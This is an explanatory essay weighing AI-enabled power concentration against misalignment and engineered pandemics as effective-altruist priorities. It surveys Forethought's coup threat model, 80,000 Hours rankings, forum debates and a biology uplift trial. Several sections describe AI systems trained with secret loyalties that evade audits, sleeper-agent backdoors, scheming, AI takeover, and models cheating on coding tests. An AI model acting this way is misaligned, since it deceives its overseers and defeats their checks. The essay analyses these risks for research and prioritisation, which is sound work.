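# Should misalignment or engineered pandemics rank above AI-enabled power concentration?

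## How power concentration came to be ranked beside misalignment and pandemics

Power concentration here means a small group of humans using AI to gain vast, unchecked power over everyone else. In 2025 several researchers argued that preventing it is among the most urgent problems in the world. Their claim started a dispute within effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. They disagree about where the next capable person or the next dollar should go.

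That person has two older alternatives, misalignment and biorisk. Misalignment means an AI system pursuing goals that its makers and users did not intend. People fear it could lead to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world to pursue their own goals against human wishes. Biorisk is the risk of a catastrophic pandemic, here mainly one that starts from an engineered pathogen. Power concentration resembles AI takeover in most respects except who ends up in charge. In its extreme form, human takeover, one person or a small group controls the world through AI that obeys them.

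80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, keeps a public ranking of world problems to which much of the debate refers. It compares problems on scale (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how few people and how little money a problem receives relative to its size) and solvability (how far extra work would help). An extra person has the greatest impact where a problem is big, solvable and neglected all at once, as Benjamin Todd puts it in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. Effective altruists often write the test as a product:

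Good done by one more person = (good done by solving 1% of the problem) × (% of the problem that 1% more effort solves) × (% that one more person adds to the effort)

The last term is neglectedness, and it can outweigh the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on one problem and 50 on another that is half as large. A newcomer adds 0.1% to the first workforce and 2% to the second. If 1% more effort solves the same share of either problem, the newcomer does ten times as much good on the smaller one. So someone can think AI takeover is the larger danger and still send the next recruit to work on power concentration. The result depends heavily on that assumption about effort, though. In a new field, nobody may know yet what works, and then the middle term, the share of the problem that 1% more effort solves, could be close to zero.

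### The Forethought report

The case for power concentration came largely from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* listed power-concentrating mechanisms among its "grand challenges", alongside AI takeover and highly destructive technologies. On 15 April, Forethought published a detailed threat model, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar.

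In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group seizes power over a state, using AI in place of human supporters. Even a dictator today needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do all their jobs would remove the need to win them over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar have in mind AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and that can run robots good enough to replace soldiers. Such AI was far beyond anything that existed when they wrote. They identify three risk factors.

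An AI workforce could end up loyal to a single leader even if nobody plans a coup. In one scenario, a military buys AI-controlled robots during a crisis with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose their force, because AI could do the strikers' work.

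AI systems could also be trained to have secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve one person or group. The authors worry most about the leaders of AI companies. A chief executive who has replaced the research staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to its successors, until loyal systems that had passed their security tests were running military hardware.

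The remaining factor is exclusive access. Once AI can do AI research, the leading project might pull far ahead of its rivals, and a few executives or officials might keep its best systems to themselves, citing security. They could use those systems to design weapons, hack military systems or plan a more traditional seizure of power. Exclusive access also makes the other two dangers worse, since outsiders with weaker AI would struggle to detect a secret loyalty planted by stronger AI.

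An AI-enabled coup is a threat whether or not alignment is solved. If AI systems do what their controllers want, a coup leader has a reliable army. If the systems only appear to obey, the leader may still attempt a coup, succeed for a while, and then lose power to the AI.

A coup in one country would be terrible, but the case for ranking it with AI takeover depends on two further steps. First, the country that leads in AI might come to dominate all the others, so whoever seized it could go on to control the world. Second, the new rulers could use AI to preserve their goals indefinitely. This would be a case of lock-in, an event that fixes some feature of the world for an extremely long time. Forethought presents both steps only as possibilities. It is more confident that countermeasures such as audits for secret loyalties, rules against AI helping with coups and wider sharing of AI capabilities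 could bring the risk down to very low levels if work starts at once, though it concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections.

The report calls preventing AI-enabled coups a top priority for anyone committed to defending democracy and freedom. Davidson made the direct comparison with misalignment when introducing the report on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. Davidson judged the risk comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected, and added in a footnote that the case would stay strong even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. Davidson also stressed that the two threats are similar. In both, superhuman AI spreads through companies, government and the army while serving a hidden purpose, and many of the same safeguards would help against either.

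### From a short page to the second-ranked problem

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as its top problem since 2016, but it mainly meant AI with goals at odds with human interests. In April 2025 it published a short page, *AI-enabled power grabs*, which drew largely on the Forethought report. The page described AI developers seizing control, military coups with AI-controlled weapons, and political leaders entrenching themselves with AI surveillance and policing. On secret loyalties, it cited an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained "sleeper agent" models that behaved normally until they encountered a trigger. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. The page concluded only that secret loyalties may be possible.

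In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* placed power grabs near the top, replacing an older entry on "stable totalitarianism". 80,000 Hours thought the problem was so neglected that it might be even more important for extra people to work on than AI takeover. But it also thought the problem might look less pressing once more people had studied it, or might add little risk if the other problems on the list got proper attention.

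Hadshar then wrote a much fuller version, *Extreme power concentration*, which 80,000 Hours lists as an October 2025 update. It moves the focus from coups to an end state in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. A coup in one country would not be enough, since no single government makes all those decisions today. Hadshar describes three routes that could combine to produce that end state.

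On power grabs, the profile follows the Forethought report closely. A small force might be enough to seize power, because coups succeed when other troops don't intervene. In 1967, for example, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey. Hadshar acknowledges that the hidden objectives researchers have so far trained into AI are basic and easy to detect, but worries that auditors might miss future ones if they lack access or if their own AI is too far behind.

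Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because citizens work and pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. More speculatively, a country or company with a monopoly on the best AI might outgrow the rest of the world. At hypothetical growth rates of 30% a year for the leader and 3% for everyone else, a leader that began with half of world output would have 99% of it after about twenty years. But the leader would have to meet demanding conditions: start with that half, give up gains from trade, and stop its technology from leaking for the whole period.

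**Epistemic interference** could keep people from noticing that they are losing power or from coordinating to resist. It could come from secrecy, the speed of change, AI advisers biased towards their makers, or lobbying tailored to each legislator. This is the least studied of the three routes. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post announcing the piece, Hadshar suspects that it may matter a great deal and may have an early point of no return, but found surprisingly little analysis of how it would happen.

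Each route feeds the others, because wealth buys political influence and a confused public is easier to strip of both wealth and influence. The harms Hadshar expects include tyranny, the loss of any political say for almost everyone, and a regime that neither strikes nor a dictator's death could end. Hadshar is personally persuaded by common sense and a dislike of a universe under one dominant actor, reasoning the forum post describes as "very woolly". The post presents the profile as an interim overview, in a field with no consensus yet on how to think about the problem.

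The profile calls the probability of such power concentration high enough to be very concerning. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post published on 26 November 2026 and linked from Forethought's newsletter, gives a more precise guess, about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. That figure assumes that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task) arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so it isn't directly comparable to an unconditional estimate of AI takeover. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the figure implies a risk of about 12%, plus any risk in the cases where at least one fails. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government. Routes through an AI company leader alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because a company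 has to get past its own government.

### What the rating says

80,000 Hours gives power concentration its top label, "highest priority", which its *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* also carries.

80,000 Hours' profile on power concentration still names AI takeover as "our top rated problem". It also tells most people to bear the risk of power concentration in mind for now and not to work on it directly. The field is young and has few jobs, and clumsy efforts could backfire by giving ambitious people ideas or by setting off a scramble for power. Stronger government oversight of AI companies, for example, might stop a company from seizing power but make it easier for an official to do so. For the few who are well placed to contribute, the profile says the problem is "pretty likely to be your best option". This recommendation is narrower than the ranking suggests, and it rests on a profile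 that 80,000 Hours classes as "exploratory", while it classes its profile on power-seeking AI as "in-depth".

The Forethought report and the 80,000 Hours rating are not independent judgements. Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, co-wrote the report and wrote the profile behind the rating, and 80,000 Hours names Forethought among the sources it relies on when comparing problems.

In March 2026, 80,000 Hours ranked misaligned AI first, power concentration second and catastrophic pandemics third. Its *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed the three problems in that order on 17 September, though the first was now called "Loss of control".

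### A survey that put power concentration first

One small poll went further than 80,000 Hours and ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first. William MacAskill posted the results in a comment on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site. Respondents at the February Existential Security Summit ranked nine areas by where they would assign a highly capable person who could work productively on anything. Misaligned, power-seeking AI came second. AI's effect on how people reason and coordinate tied for third with governance after the arrival of human-level AI, and biorisk came fifth.

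MacAskill attached "massive caveats" to the result. Only 16 people answered, and those who chose to fill in the form may not have been typical even of the summit's attendees. The ranking used a Borda count, which awards points by position, so an area can win by being nearly everyone's second choice. The question also set aside personal fit, which can matter more in career decisions than the choice of problem. MacAskill offered the result as some evidence that priorities had shifted, in reply to a post asking why people who care about the very long run now worried less about extinction. It is decent evidence of a shift within one small group, but very little evidence about whether the shift was right.

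Critics have raised three main objections to ranking power concentration beside misalignment and pandemics. Some argue that misaligned AI matters more than a takeover by humans. Others argue that engineered pandemics are a nearer danger, or one that is easier to reduce with extra work. A third group accepts that power concentration is a serious problem but thinks that scarce people and money would do more good elsewhere.

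## The case for putting misalignment first

People who rank misalignment first rarely deny that a tyrant with obedient AI would be terrible. Some think that nobody could control a superintelligence, so any attempt to rule through one would end in AI takeover. Others think that AI takeover is more likely than human tyranny, or that AI rulers would do worse things with the world than human rulers would.

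### Whether anyone could control a superintelligence

Joe Rogero, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the first of these arguments in *A conversation on concentration of power*, a dialogue posted on the EA Forum on 2 April 2026. One speaker fears that a technologist such as Elon Musk will build a superintelligence and rule forever. The other agrees that AI already helps with surveillance and censorship, but thinks permanent rule is very unlikely and explains what it would require.

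Suppose an AI does exactly what its owner says, and the owner tells it to terraform Mars. The job needs enormous resources, and Earth has plenty of them. The owner could add "don't use up the Earth" or "leave people enough to live on", but no list of exceptions covers everything, so the AI still has to decide what is acceptable in the cases the list leaves out.

Suppose instead that the AI does what its owner means. It would need to know whether it may cut down half of California's redwoods to make room for solar panels, or how many laws it may break to reach Mars a few months sooner. Asking about every trade-off would slow it enormously. Predicting the answers would take a very detailed model of the owner, and even a perfect model wouldn't settle what to do when people's wishes conflict. The owner might also answer the same question differently depending on how the AI puts it, and a superintelligence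 could easily influence the answer. If the AI obeys every whim, including drunken orders, it will destroy things the owner cares about. It will also have a reason to steer the owner towards requests that are easy to satisfy. Rogero expects this to end with an AI running the world through a human puppet, or with no humans left at all.

To avoid that, the AI would have to care about what its owner would want after careful reflection, and about what kind of person the owner was becoming. This is close to an old alignment proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The only difference is that this AI would serve one person instead of everybody. So anyone who could build a truly loyal superintelligence would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Rogero accepts that power concentration would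 then be a danger, and that a moral monster in charge would ruin the future. But on most current paths, Rogero expects the creator to die along with everyone else. Rogero also thinks whom AI should serve is the more solvable question, given good governance and the understanding that would come from solving alignment.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute reaches a similar conclusion in *Control Inversion*, summarised by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 435*. Aguirre argues that as AI becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous, it stops granting power as a tool does and starts to absorb it. Whoever won a race to superintelligence would then be in conflict with something faster and more strategic than any human. As Clark reads it, people could give up control without meaning to, even if the AI killed no one.

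The case for putting misalignment first depends on how much middle ground there is between an AI that fails its owner completely and one that is fully aligned. Rogero concedes that some possible AI would probably impose a ruler's whims on the world without ruining the ruler too, but thinks it would be very hard to build on purpose. The dialogue's thought experiments support this best for huge, open-ended projects like terraforming a planet. But a ruler could give narrower orders, such as guarding a palace or reading everyone's messages, which don't require an AI to work out anybody's deepest values.

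The only commenter on the dialogue argues that the tools of stable totalitarianism, such as total surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI-assisted internal security, require strictly weaker AI than extinction through misalignment does. If so, a tyranny could be in place before Rogero's problem came up. This is a good reply for a coup in one country, but a weaker defence of the extreme case, in which a few people control the whole future. A regime that relied on weaker AI would have to stop everyone, itself included, from building superintelligence, or it would face the control problem too.

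The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* supposes instead that people solve alignment, in which case whoever operates the AI gains immense power. Rogero would agree with that conditional claim. Much of the dispute over ranking is about how hard alignment is, and so how likely people are to solve it. Someone who gives alignment a 10% chance of success will think rule through a loyal superintelligence matters in only one future in ten, while someone who gives it an 80% chance will see such rule as the main remaining danger.

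Hadshar doubts that it's worth insisting on a sharp line between the two kinds of takeover. In some rough notes on the EA Forum, Hadshar draws a grid whose axes are whether humans or AIs end up with the power, and whether they sought it or gained it through forces such as competition. Hadshar treats both axes as spectrums, and doesn't find it obvious that power in human hands is better. Rogero's puppet ruler would fall somewhere in the middle of the grid. But Hadshar doesn't merge the two problems. Hadshar prefers finer categories, and points out that a misaligned takeover might leave power spread among many AIs, so that power is transferred without being concentrated.

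### Which takeover is likelier

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Shlegeris, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of misaligned AI takeover at about 35%. He put the chance that something goes catastrophically wrong during the development of AI at about 50%, which includes the 35% as well as authoritarian takeovers and power grabs by people who do very bad things.

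Subtraction leaves about 15% for everything other than AI takeover, so on these figures AI takeover is more than twice as likely as all the other catastrophes combined. Greenblatt left out cases where power later spreads out again or where the people who hold it behave fairly reasonably, so the 15% isn't the chance that a small group gains control. The rough 12% derived from *Paths to extreme power concentration* includes cases where the few people in control rule well, so the two numbers measure different things.

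A commenter on LessWrong reversed this order, giving about 40% to "something in the ballpark of" gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy. The commenter gave 20% to AI scheming, in which a system hides its real goals from its developers, and about 10% to a direct takeover once developers had taken precautions. But the 40% covers more than human takeover. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in the economy, politics and culture, without anyone needing to seize power. Some of those futures would have no human rulers at all, so it doesn't follow that human takeover is four times as likely as AI takeover.

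One EA Forum essayist is more optimistic about both risks, estimating a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone and about an 8% chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future.

These people disagree most about misalignment. Their figures for AI takeover range from 2.6% to 35%, a more than thirteenfold difference. Their figures for the alternatives range from 8% to 40%, a fivefold difference, even though each person counts different things. None of the numbers comes from a model anyone could check. Even if Greenblatt is right, a difference in neglectedness could easily outweigh a roughly twofold difference in likelihood.

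### Whether AI rulers would be worse

Misalignment could also come first if an AI would make much worse use of the world than a human dictator. Preventing AI takeover would then matter more even if AI and human takeover were equally likely. Tom Davidson questioned that assumption about AI on LessWrong in January 2025, in what Davidson called rough notes. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* is a tidier version.

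Davidson starts by comparing a random human with a random human-level AI, and expects the AI to meet human moral standards better. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in people, and ordinary life often still does. Developers choose what to reward in an AI and can watch its behaviour, and even its thinking, far more closely than any society can watch its members. Davidson found the AI models of the time more patient, honest and selfless than people.

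But the comparison has to be between the humans who would seize power and the AIs that would, rather than between random members of each group. Because AI values are much more uncertain, the AIs that seize power could have worse values than the humans who do, even if AIs have better values on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score values so that higher is better. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If only those who score below −1 seize power, 16% of each group will do so. The humans among them will average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.

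Davidson presents a version of this model and then partly withdraws it. Whether an agent seizes power may depend less on its long-term goals than on whether it respects laws, property and human correction. An AI takeover would show that training had failed to instil that restraint, but it would be weaker evidence that training had failed to make the AI care about good things.

The sort of person who would take over the world is also likely to be narcissistic, ruthless or worse, and could be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. People are also more prone to huge blunders, for example in handling threats from other powerful actors. However, many cruel rulers are cruel because it helps them keep power, and someone with total control and unlimited wealth would have less need for cruelty. Davidson still leans towards preferring AI takeover, even when comparing only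 the humans and AIs that take over, though the title claims only that human takeover *might* be worse.

Some replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* dispute its starting point. One commenter objected that AI models have never faced the temptations that people face, and that people also claim to behave better than they do. Another collected experiments in which language models played economic games. GPT-3.5 cooperated in about 65% of prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for human players. But in a repeated donation game, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate while groups of GPT-4o agents all ended up defecting. The same commenter pointed out that the models had nothing to gain or lose in any of these games. The models are also several generations old now.

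### What heavier reinforcement learning does to motives

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought Davidson was right only if alignment is easy. AI trained mostly on human text, with a little feedback on its behavior, might well turn out as Davidson described. But Hubinger expected developers to move to much more outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding at tasks, as OpenAI had done with its o1 model. He thought alignment was likely to be much harder under that kind of training.

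Davidson asked whether this affected how bad an AI takeover would be, or only how likely it was. A commenter answered that it affected both, since the difficulty of alignment also determines what values the AI ends up with. Another replied that developers could still control an AI's values by controlling its training data. Davidson had already warned in notes that future systems might do most of their training in automated environments and come to value finishing on time, using resources well and skipping whatever the task doesn't strictly require. An AI with those drives could take over and do little that humans would value. Davidson suggested training coding systems inside simulated companies, where they would get feedback on how they treated colleagues and customers.

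Experience with reinforcement learning supports part of Hubinger's worry. Another commenter in the thread pointed out that neural networks trained this way routinely learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. In a standard example, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Language models rewarded for passing coding tests have also sometimes learned to cheat on the tests instead of fixing the code.

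One reply was that this evidence partly misses Davidson's point. Davidson had argued that AI would care about things humans can recognise, not necessarily exactly what its developers asked for, and anyone can understand the goal of running to the end of a level. The commenter accepted the criticism but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to put into human terms, though they admitted they knew of no strong evidence for that.

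Failures like these are a reason not to assume that future AI will be as considerate as the chatbots of early 2025 seemed to be. They aren't evidence that a system would seek power, or of how it would use that power. Nobody has been able to test whether an AI that took over would have worse values than a human who did.

### Extinction and unconstrained dictators

The commenter in the thread who raised the problem of unintended goals also objected that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction. Almost no competent human wants everyone dead, but a misaligned AI would have unpredictable goals, and many possible goals would lead to extinction as a side effect.

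AI takeover needn't mean extinction, though. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt guesses that if AI took over, about half of the people alive would die in expectation, with around a 25% chance of human extinction. One route to mass death is an industrial race between AIs that can't coordinate, in which keeping humans alive would require an AI to give up a large share of its resources.

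A commenter replied to the extinction argument that nobody knows what a human with absolute power would do, because no one has ever had it. Past conquerors had to get along with at least some people. Hitler protected an inner circle while committing genocide, but he needed followers to stay in power. The commenter found it plausible that Hitler would have killed more than 95% of humanity if he hadn't needed followers and could have replaced anyone with AI. A dictator who is merely indifferent to other people could be as deadly as an indifferent AI.

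The first commenter answered that most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people, whether love or having everyone cower in fear, so a dictator would want to keep some of them around. And things can still improve while humans survive, whereas extinction is permanent. The other commenter expected AI companions to become more appealing than human ones, which would remove even the selfish reason to keep people alive. Neither had evidence about rulers in a similar position, but the exchange weakens the claim that a human ruler would at least keep humanity going. The selection effect in Davidson's argument weakens it further, because an average person's need for company is little evidence of what someone who wanted to rule the world would need.

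*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, another LessWrong essay, is cautiously optimistic about human rulers. Its author argues that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that near-perfect power and knowledge are the best possible circumstances. On this view, a ruler nobody can overthrow has nothing to fear, and most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. Even slight goodwill would be enough if the ruler could tell a superintelligence to improve everyone's lives. In later discussion, the author acknowledged that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power, and didn't want anyone to build obedient superintelligence because of this argument. One critic replied that comfort makes people complacent, and asked readers to imagine a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and never has to grow up.

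One reader of Davidson's post thought, with significant uncertainty, that its own arguments favoured human rulers in expectation. That reading is reasonable, because Davidson's case for AI relies on today's training methods continuing to produce kind systems, which the notes themselves give reasons to doubt.

Another reply in the thread pointed out that extra work on alignment makes a difference where humanity would otherwise have only just failed to align AI. An AI that came close to being aligned is more likely to have kept some human values than one that was never close, so preventing its takeover gains less than the worst scenarios suggest. The average AI takeover therefore isn't quite the right thing to compare with the average future under human control when deciding whether to work on alignment.

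## The case for putting engineered pandemics first

One can argue for moving people into biosecurity while accepting that AI is the larger danger. In *Ajeya's Quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum, Ajeya Cotra (2025) put the existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently losing most of what humanity could achieve) at about 20–30% from AI and about 1–3% from biology. Even so, Cotra bet in a 2 October post that a number of generalists should probably leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity, meaning people who are good at operations, writing, conceptual research or simply getting things done.

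Cotra thought biosecurity was much more neglected than AI and had plenty of straightforward work that could greatly reduce the problem, such as detecting pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment and developing sterilisation technology. Such work is harder to find in AI, particularly outside technical safety research. Cotra, who works on AI, admitted to not having thought deeply about biosecurity and to relying partly on others' judgment of how large the risk is. Julian Hazell, in *julianhazell's quick takes*, endorsed the advice with a similar disclaimer.

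If we take the middle of each range, the risk from AI is 12.5 times as large. An extra person then does more good in biosecurity only if its advantages in neglectedness and solvability multiply to more than 12.5. Suppose a newcomer adds five times as large a share to the biosecurity workforce as to the AI workforce, and 1% more effort solves three times as large a share of the biosecurity problem. The combined advantage is 15, so the newcomer does slightly more good in biosecurity. If the newcomer's share is only three times as large, the combined advantage is 9, and they do more good in AI. Cotra gave no figures for neglectedness or solvability, and the ratio between the risks could be anywhere from about 7 to 30 within the two ranges.

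The forecaster Eli Lifland asked whether the percentage for biology included catastrophes that AI helps to cause, and whether the percentage for AI included AI-enabled coups and concentration of power. Lifland also objected that comparing percentages of existential risk ignores the value of making a surviving civilisation better.

Cotra replied on 6 October that the figure for biology probably included people using AI to make worse weapons, but left out a misaligned AI using a bioweapon to take over. Pandemic defences would also help against that kind of attack, so the comparison somewhat understates the value of biosecurity. Cotra didn't say whether the 20–30% included coups. But anyone moved by concerns like Lifland's and well suited to work on them had a much stronger reason to stay in AI than most people do. Cotra had in mind the great majority of generalists in AI, who were working on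 AI takeover and more ordinary misuse.

Cotra compared biosecurity with AI work in general, not with power concentration. Neglectedness favors biosecurity much less in that second comparison, because 80,000 Hours knows of only a few dozen people working on power concentration. Biosecurity's advantage over power concentration is that it has useful jobs waiting, while nobody yet knows what works against power concentration.

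The two risks could also be closer in size than they look. The earlier rough estimate of a 12% chance that a small group ends up controlling the future is six times the middle of Cotra's range for biology. But if such a takeover were only a tenth as bad as extinction, a 12% chance of it would count about as much as a 1.2% chance of extinction, which is within Cotra's range.

On 5 October the philosopher David Thorstad doubted even the 1–3%, writing that there was little evidence for existential risk from biology and that the few concrete scenarios people had offered weren't very plausible. ASB, the colleague whose numbers Cotra had largely relied on, replied with the example of mirror life, which ASB would consider an existential risk if humanity were unprepared. Mirror life would consist of synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. This is a concrete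 scenario, but it doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build such an organism.

Another EA Forum post makes a similar case about people. Its author thought that biosecurity already had funding and a clear plan, but lacked entrepreneurial people who could run a large project themselves, with or without a background in biology. AI seemed more in need of specialists in areas such as machine learning and diplomacy. The post recommended only that the next three to five such entrepreneurial people who couldn't decide between the two fields choose biosecurity.

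The plan, from the biologist Kevin Esvelt, is to delay the worst pandemics through regulation and access controls, detect them early, and defend society with protective equipment, robust supply chains and germ-killing ultraviolet light. According to one comment under the post, delay had basically failed, detection had gone fairly well, and most of the important work left was in defence. One commenter agreed that misaligned AI was the more compelling existential threat, but thought few people in the field cared only about extinction. For someone who also wants to prevent a pandemic that kills tens of millions, Cotra's 1–3% leaves out much of what biosecurity could achieve.

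### Whether extinction is a special kind of lock-in

Pandemics might also deserve priority over tyranny because extinction is permanent, whereas a dictatorship might fall. Michelle Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), posted on the EA Forum on 19 May, explains why permanence matters to longtermists, who give great weight to the distant future. They need to find actions whose effects last, but most efforts to shape the future lose their effect within years, and nearly all do over millennia. Because extinction can't be reversed, preventing it looks like an unusually reliable way to affect the far future.

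Hutchinson offered this as a reason for hesitation and didn't claim it settled the ranking, since AI might let a dictator live forever. Hutchinson ended up inclined to give risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, but worried that this was partly following the crowd.

The argument also favours misalignment more than it favours biosecurity. Hutchinson wrote that many longtermists see misaligned AI as by far the most likely cause of extinction, because humanity is fairly resilient even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people. An AI trying to get rid of people could hunt down the survivors, which a virus can't do. A pandemic that killed 90% of humanity would be the worst disaster in history, but on this argument it still might not lock in any long-term outcome.

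William MacAskill's reply on 20 May, which also reported the summit poll that placed biorisk fifth, objected to the assumption that human extinction would stop Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He expects the human species to survive in most cases where AI disempowers humanity, and AI to spread to the stars in nearly all of them. If a pandemic killed everyone, he thinks another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. He therefore put the chance that some event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars at under 1%. The chance of human extinction could be higher, because AI or another species could still reach the stars after every human had died.

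MacAskill estimated a more than 50% chance that an event by 2100 will meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. Our limited ability to foresee such effects lowers that number, but MacAskill thinks the reduction is too small to close the gap.

Vasco Grilo had earlier tried to put a number on the chance of a successor species, in a comment dated 15 May 2024 on Benjamin Todd's *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024). Grilo was discussing nuclear war and volcanoes, and took the mass extinction of 66 million years ago as a model. Grilo assumed that a new intelligent species would take 66 million years on average to evolve, doubled this to allow for further mass extinctions along the way, and gave the Earth another billion habitable years. If the waiting time follows an exponential distribution, then:

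Chance that no successor evolves in time = e^(−1,000/132) ≈ 0.05%

The answer depends heavily on the average wait, and a single past case is weak evidence about that average. If the average were a billion years, the same formula would give 37%. A pandemic that killed only humans might shorten the wait, because other primates would survive.

Tristan Katz challenged MacAskill's claim about AI, citing arguments he found compelling that disempowerment would most likely lead to extinction. MacAskill replied on 26 May that if AI disempowered humanity, the species would still have over a 50% chance of surviving past 2100, and perhaps 80% or more. Sustaining all of current civilisation would take about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so even a slight motive to keep some people alive could be enough. A commenter, Jari, asked whether the figure of under 1% allowed for mirror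 life arriving before human-level AI, or for new technologies over the next 75 years that make it much easier to destroy the world. Jari's question matters more for biosecurity, since a catastrophe that wiped out most complex life would also remove humanity's most likely successors.

Ben Millwood argued that preventing extinction has permanent effects only if the risk is high now and later falls to almost nothing. If the risk stayed at 10% a century, surviving this century's threat would give humanity about ten more centuries on average. People who expect the risk to fall usually appeal to space settlement, which would put some people out of reach of any one disaster. But Millwood pointed out that settlement could also let ideas and social structures last indefinitely. Millwood accepted that someone could still reasonably think extinction is special. So permanence is a reason to rank pandemics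 above tyranny only if we think human survival can become secure in a way that a regime can't.

### How near the danger is

A pandemic doesn't require superintelligence or an army of robots, so biorisk could rank first because it's nearer. The EA Forum post about undecided recruits argued that AI models were close to giving accurate instructions for every step of an attack, if they weren't doing so already. It also argued that knowledge was the main obstacle, and that the hands-on work wouldn't stop someone who had that knowledge.

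*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks involving skills that someone could misuse. The judges didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

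The trial found signs that AI helped modestly. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant, and its members tended to get further through each procedure. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial boost).

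The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, and far stronger models have come out since the trial ended in August 2025. The result is also weak evidence of how much AI would help a trained biologist. Still, it counts against the claim that a beginner in 2025 lacked only information.

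Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a written test of troubleshooting practical laboratory problems. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for the article were nonetheless more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices, since a disgruntled virologist could make better use of AI's help.

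AI companies had become less reassuring by then. In December 2025, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 with its third level of safeguards. It didn't think the model needed the fourth, but said it was unsure how its test results translated into real-world help for an attacker. These judgements support precautions, but they aren't estimates of how likely an attack is.

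Fatal bioterrorist attacks, however, have been rare. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Abi Olvera counts only one since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Olvera's interviewees, who have decades of laboratory experience, think attacks are rare partly because bioweapons are hard to make and partly because they are bad weapons. An attacker can't aim a virus or control when it spreads, and vaccinating one's own side would give the plan away. Bombs, guns and cyberattacks are cheaper and more predictable, and AI makes bombings and cyberattacks easier too.

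One biosecurity researcher, answering a similar objection elsewhere, pointed out that this logic fails for anyone who wants to kill people on a global scale, because nuclear weapons are nearly impossible to get and there are few other alternatives to a pandemic. The rarity of small attacks is therefore weak evidence about the chance of a huge one, which might need only one capable person with very unusual aims. Olvera also accepts that automated laboratories or new kinds of attackers could change the risk.

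Biorisk is nearer in that a terrible pandemic could start with today's technology. But the experts in Transformer's article doubted that even the best virologists could yet create a lethal, highly contagious pathogen that spreads undetected, so extinction from an engineered pandemic seems to depend on future advances, as an AI-enabled coup does. Nearness is a good reason to favour biosecurity for someone trying to prevent mass death over the next few years, but a weaker one for someone comparing permanent threats to humanity's future.

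### Sharing AI without spreading weapons

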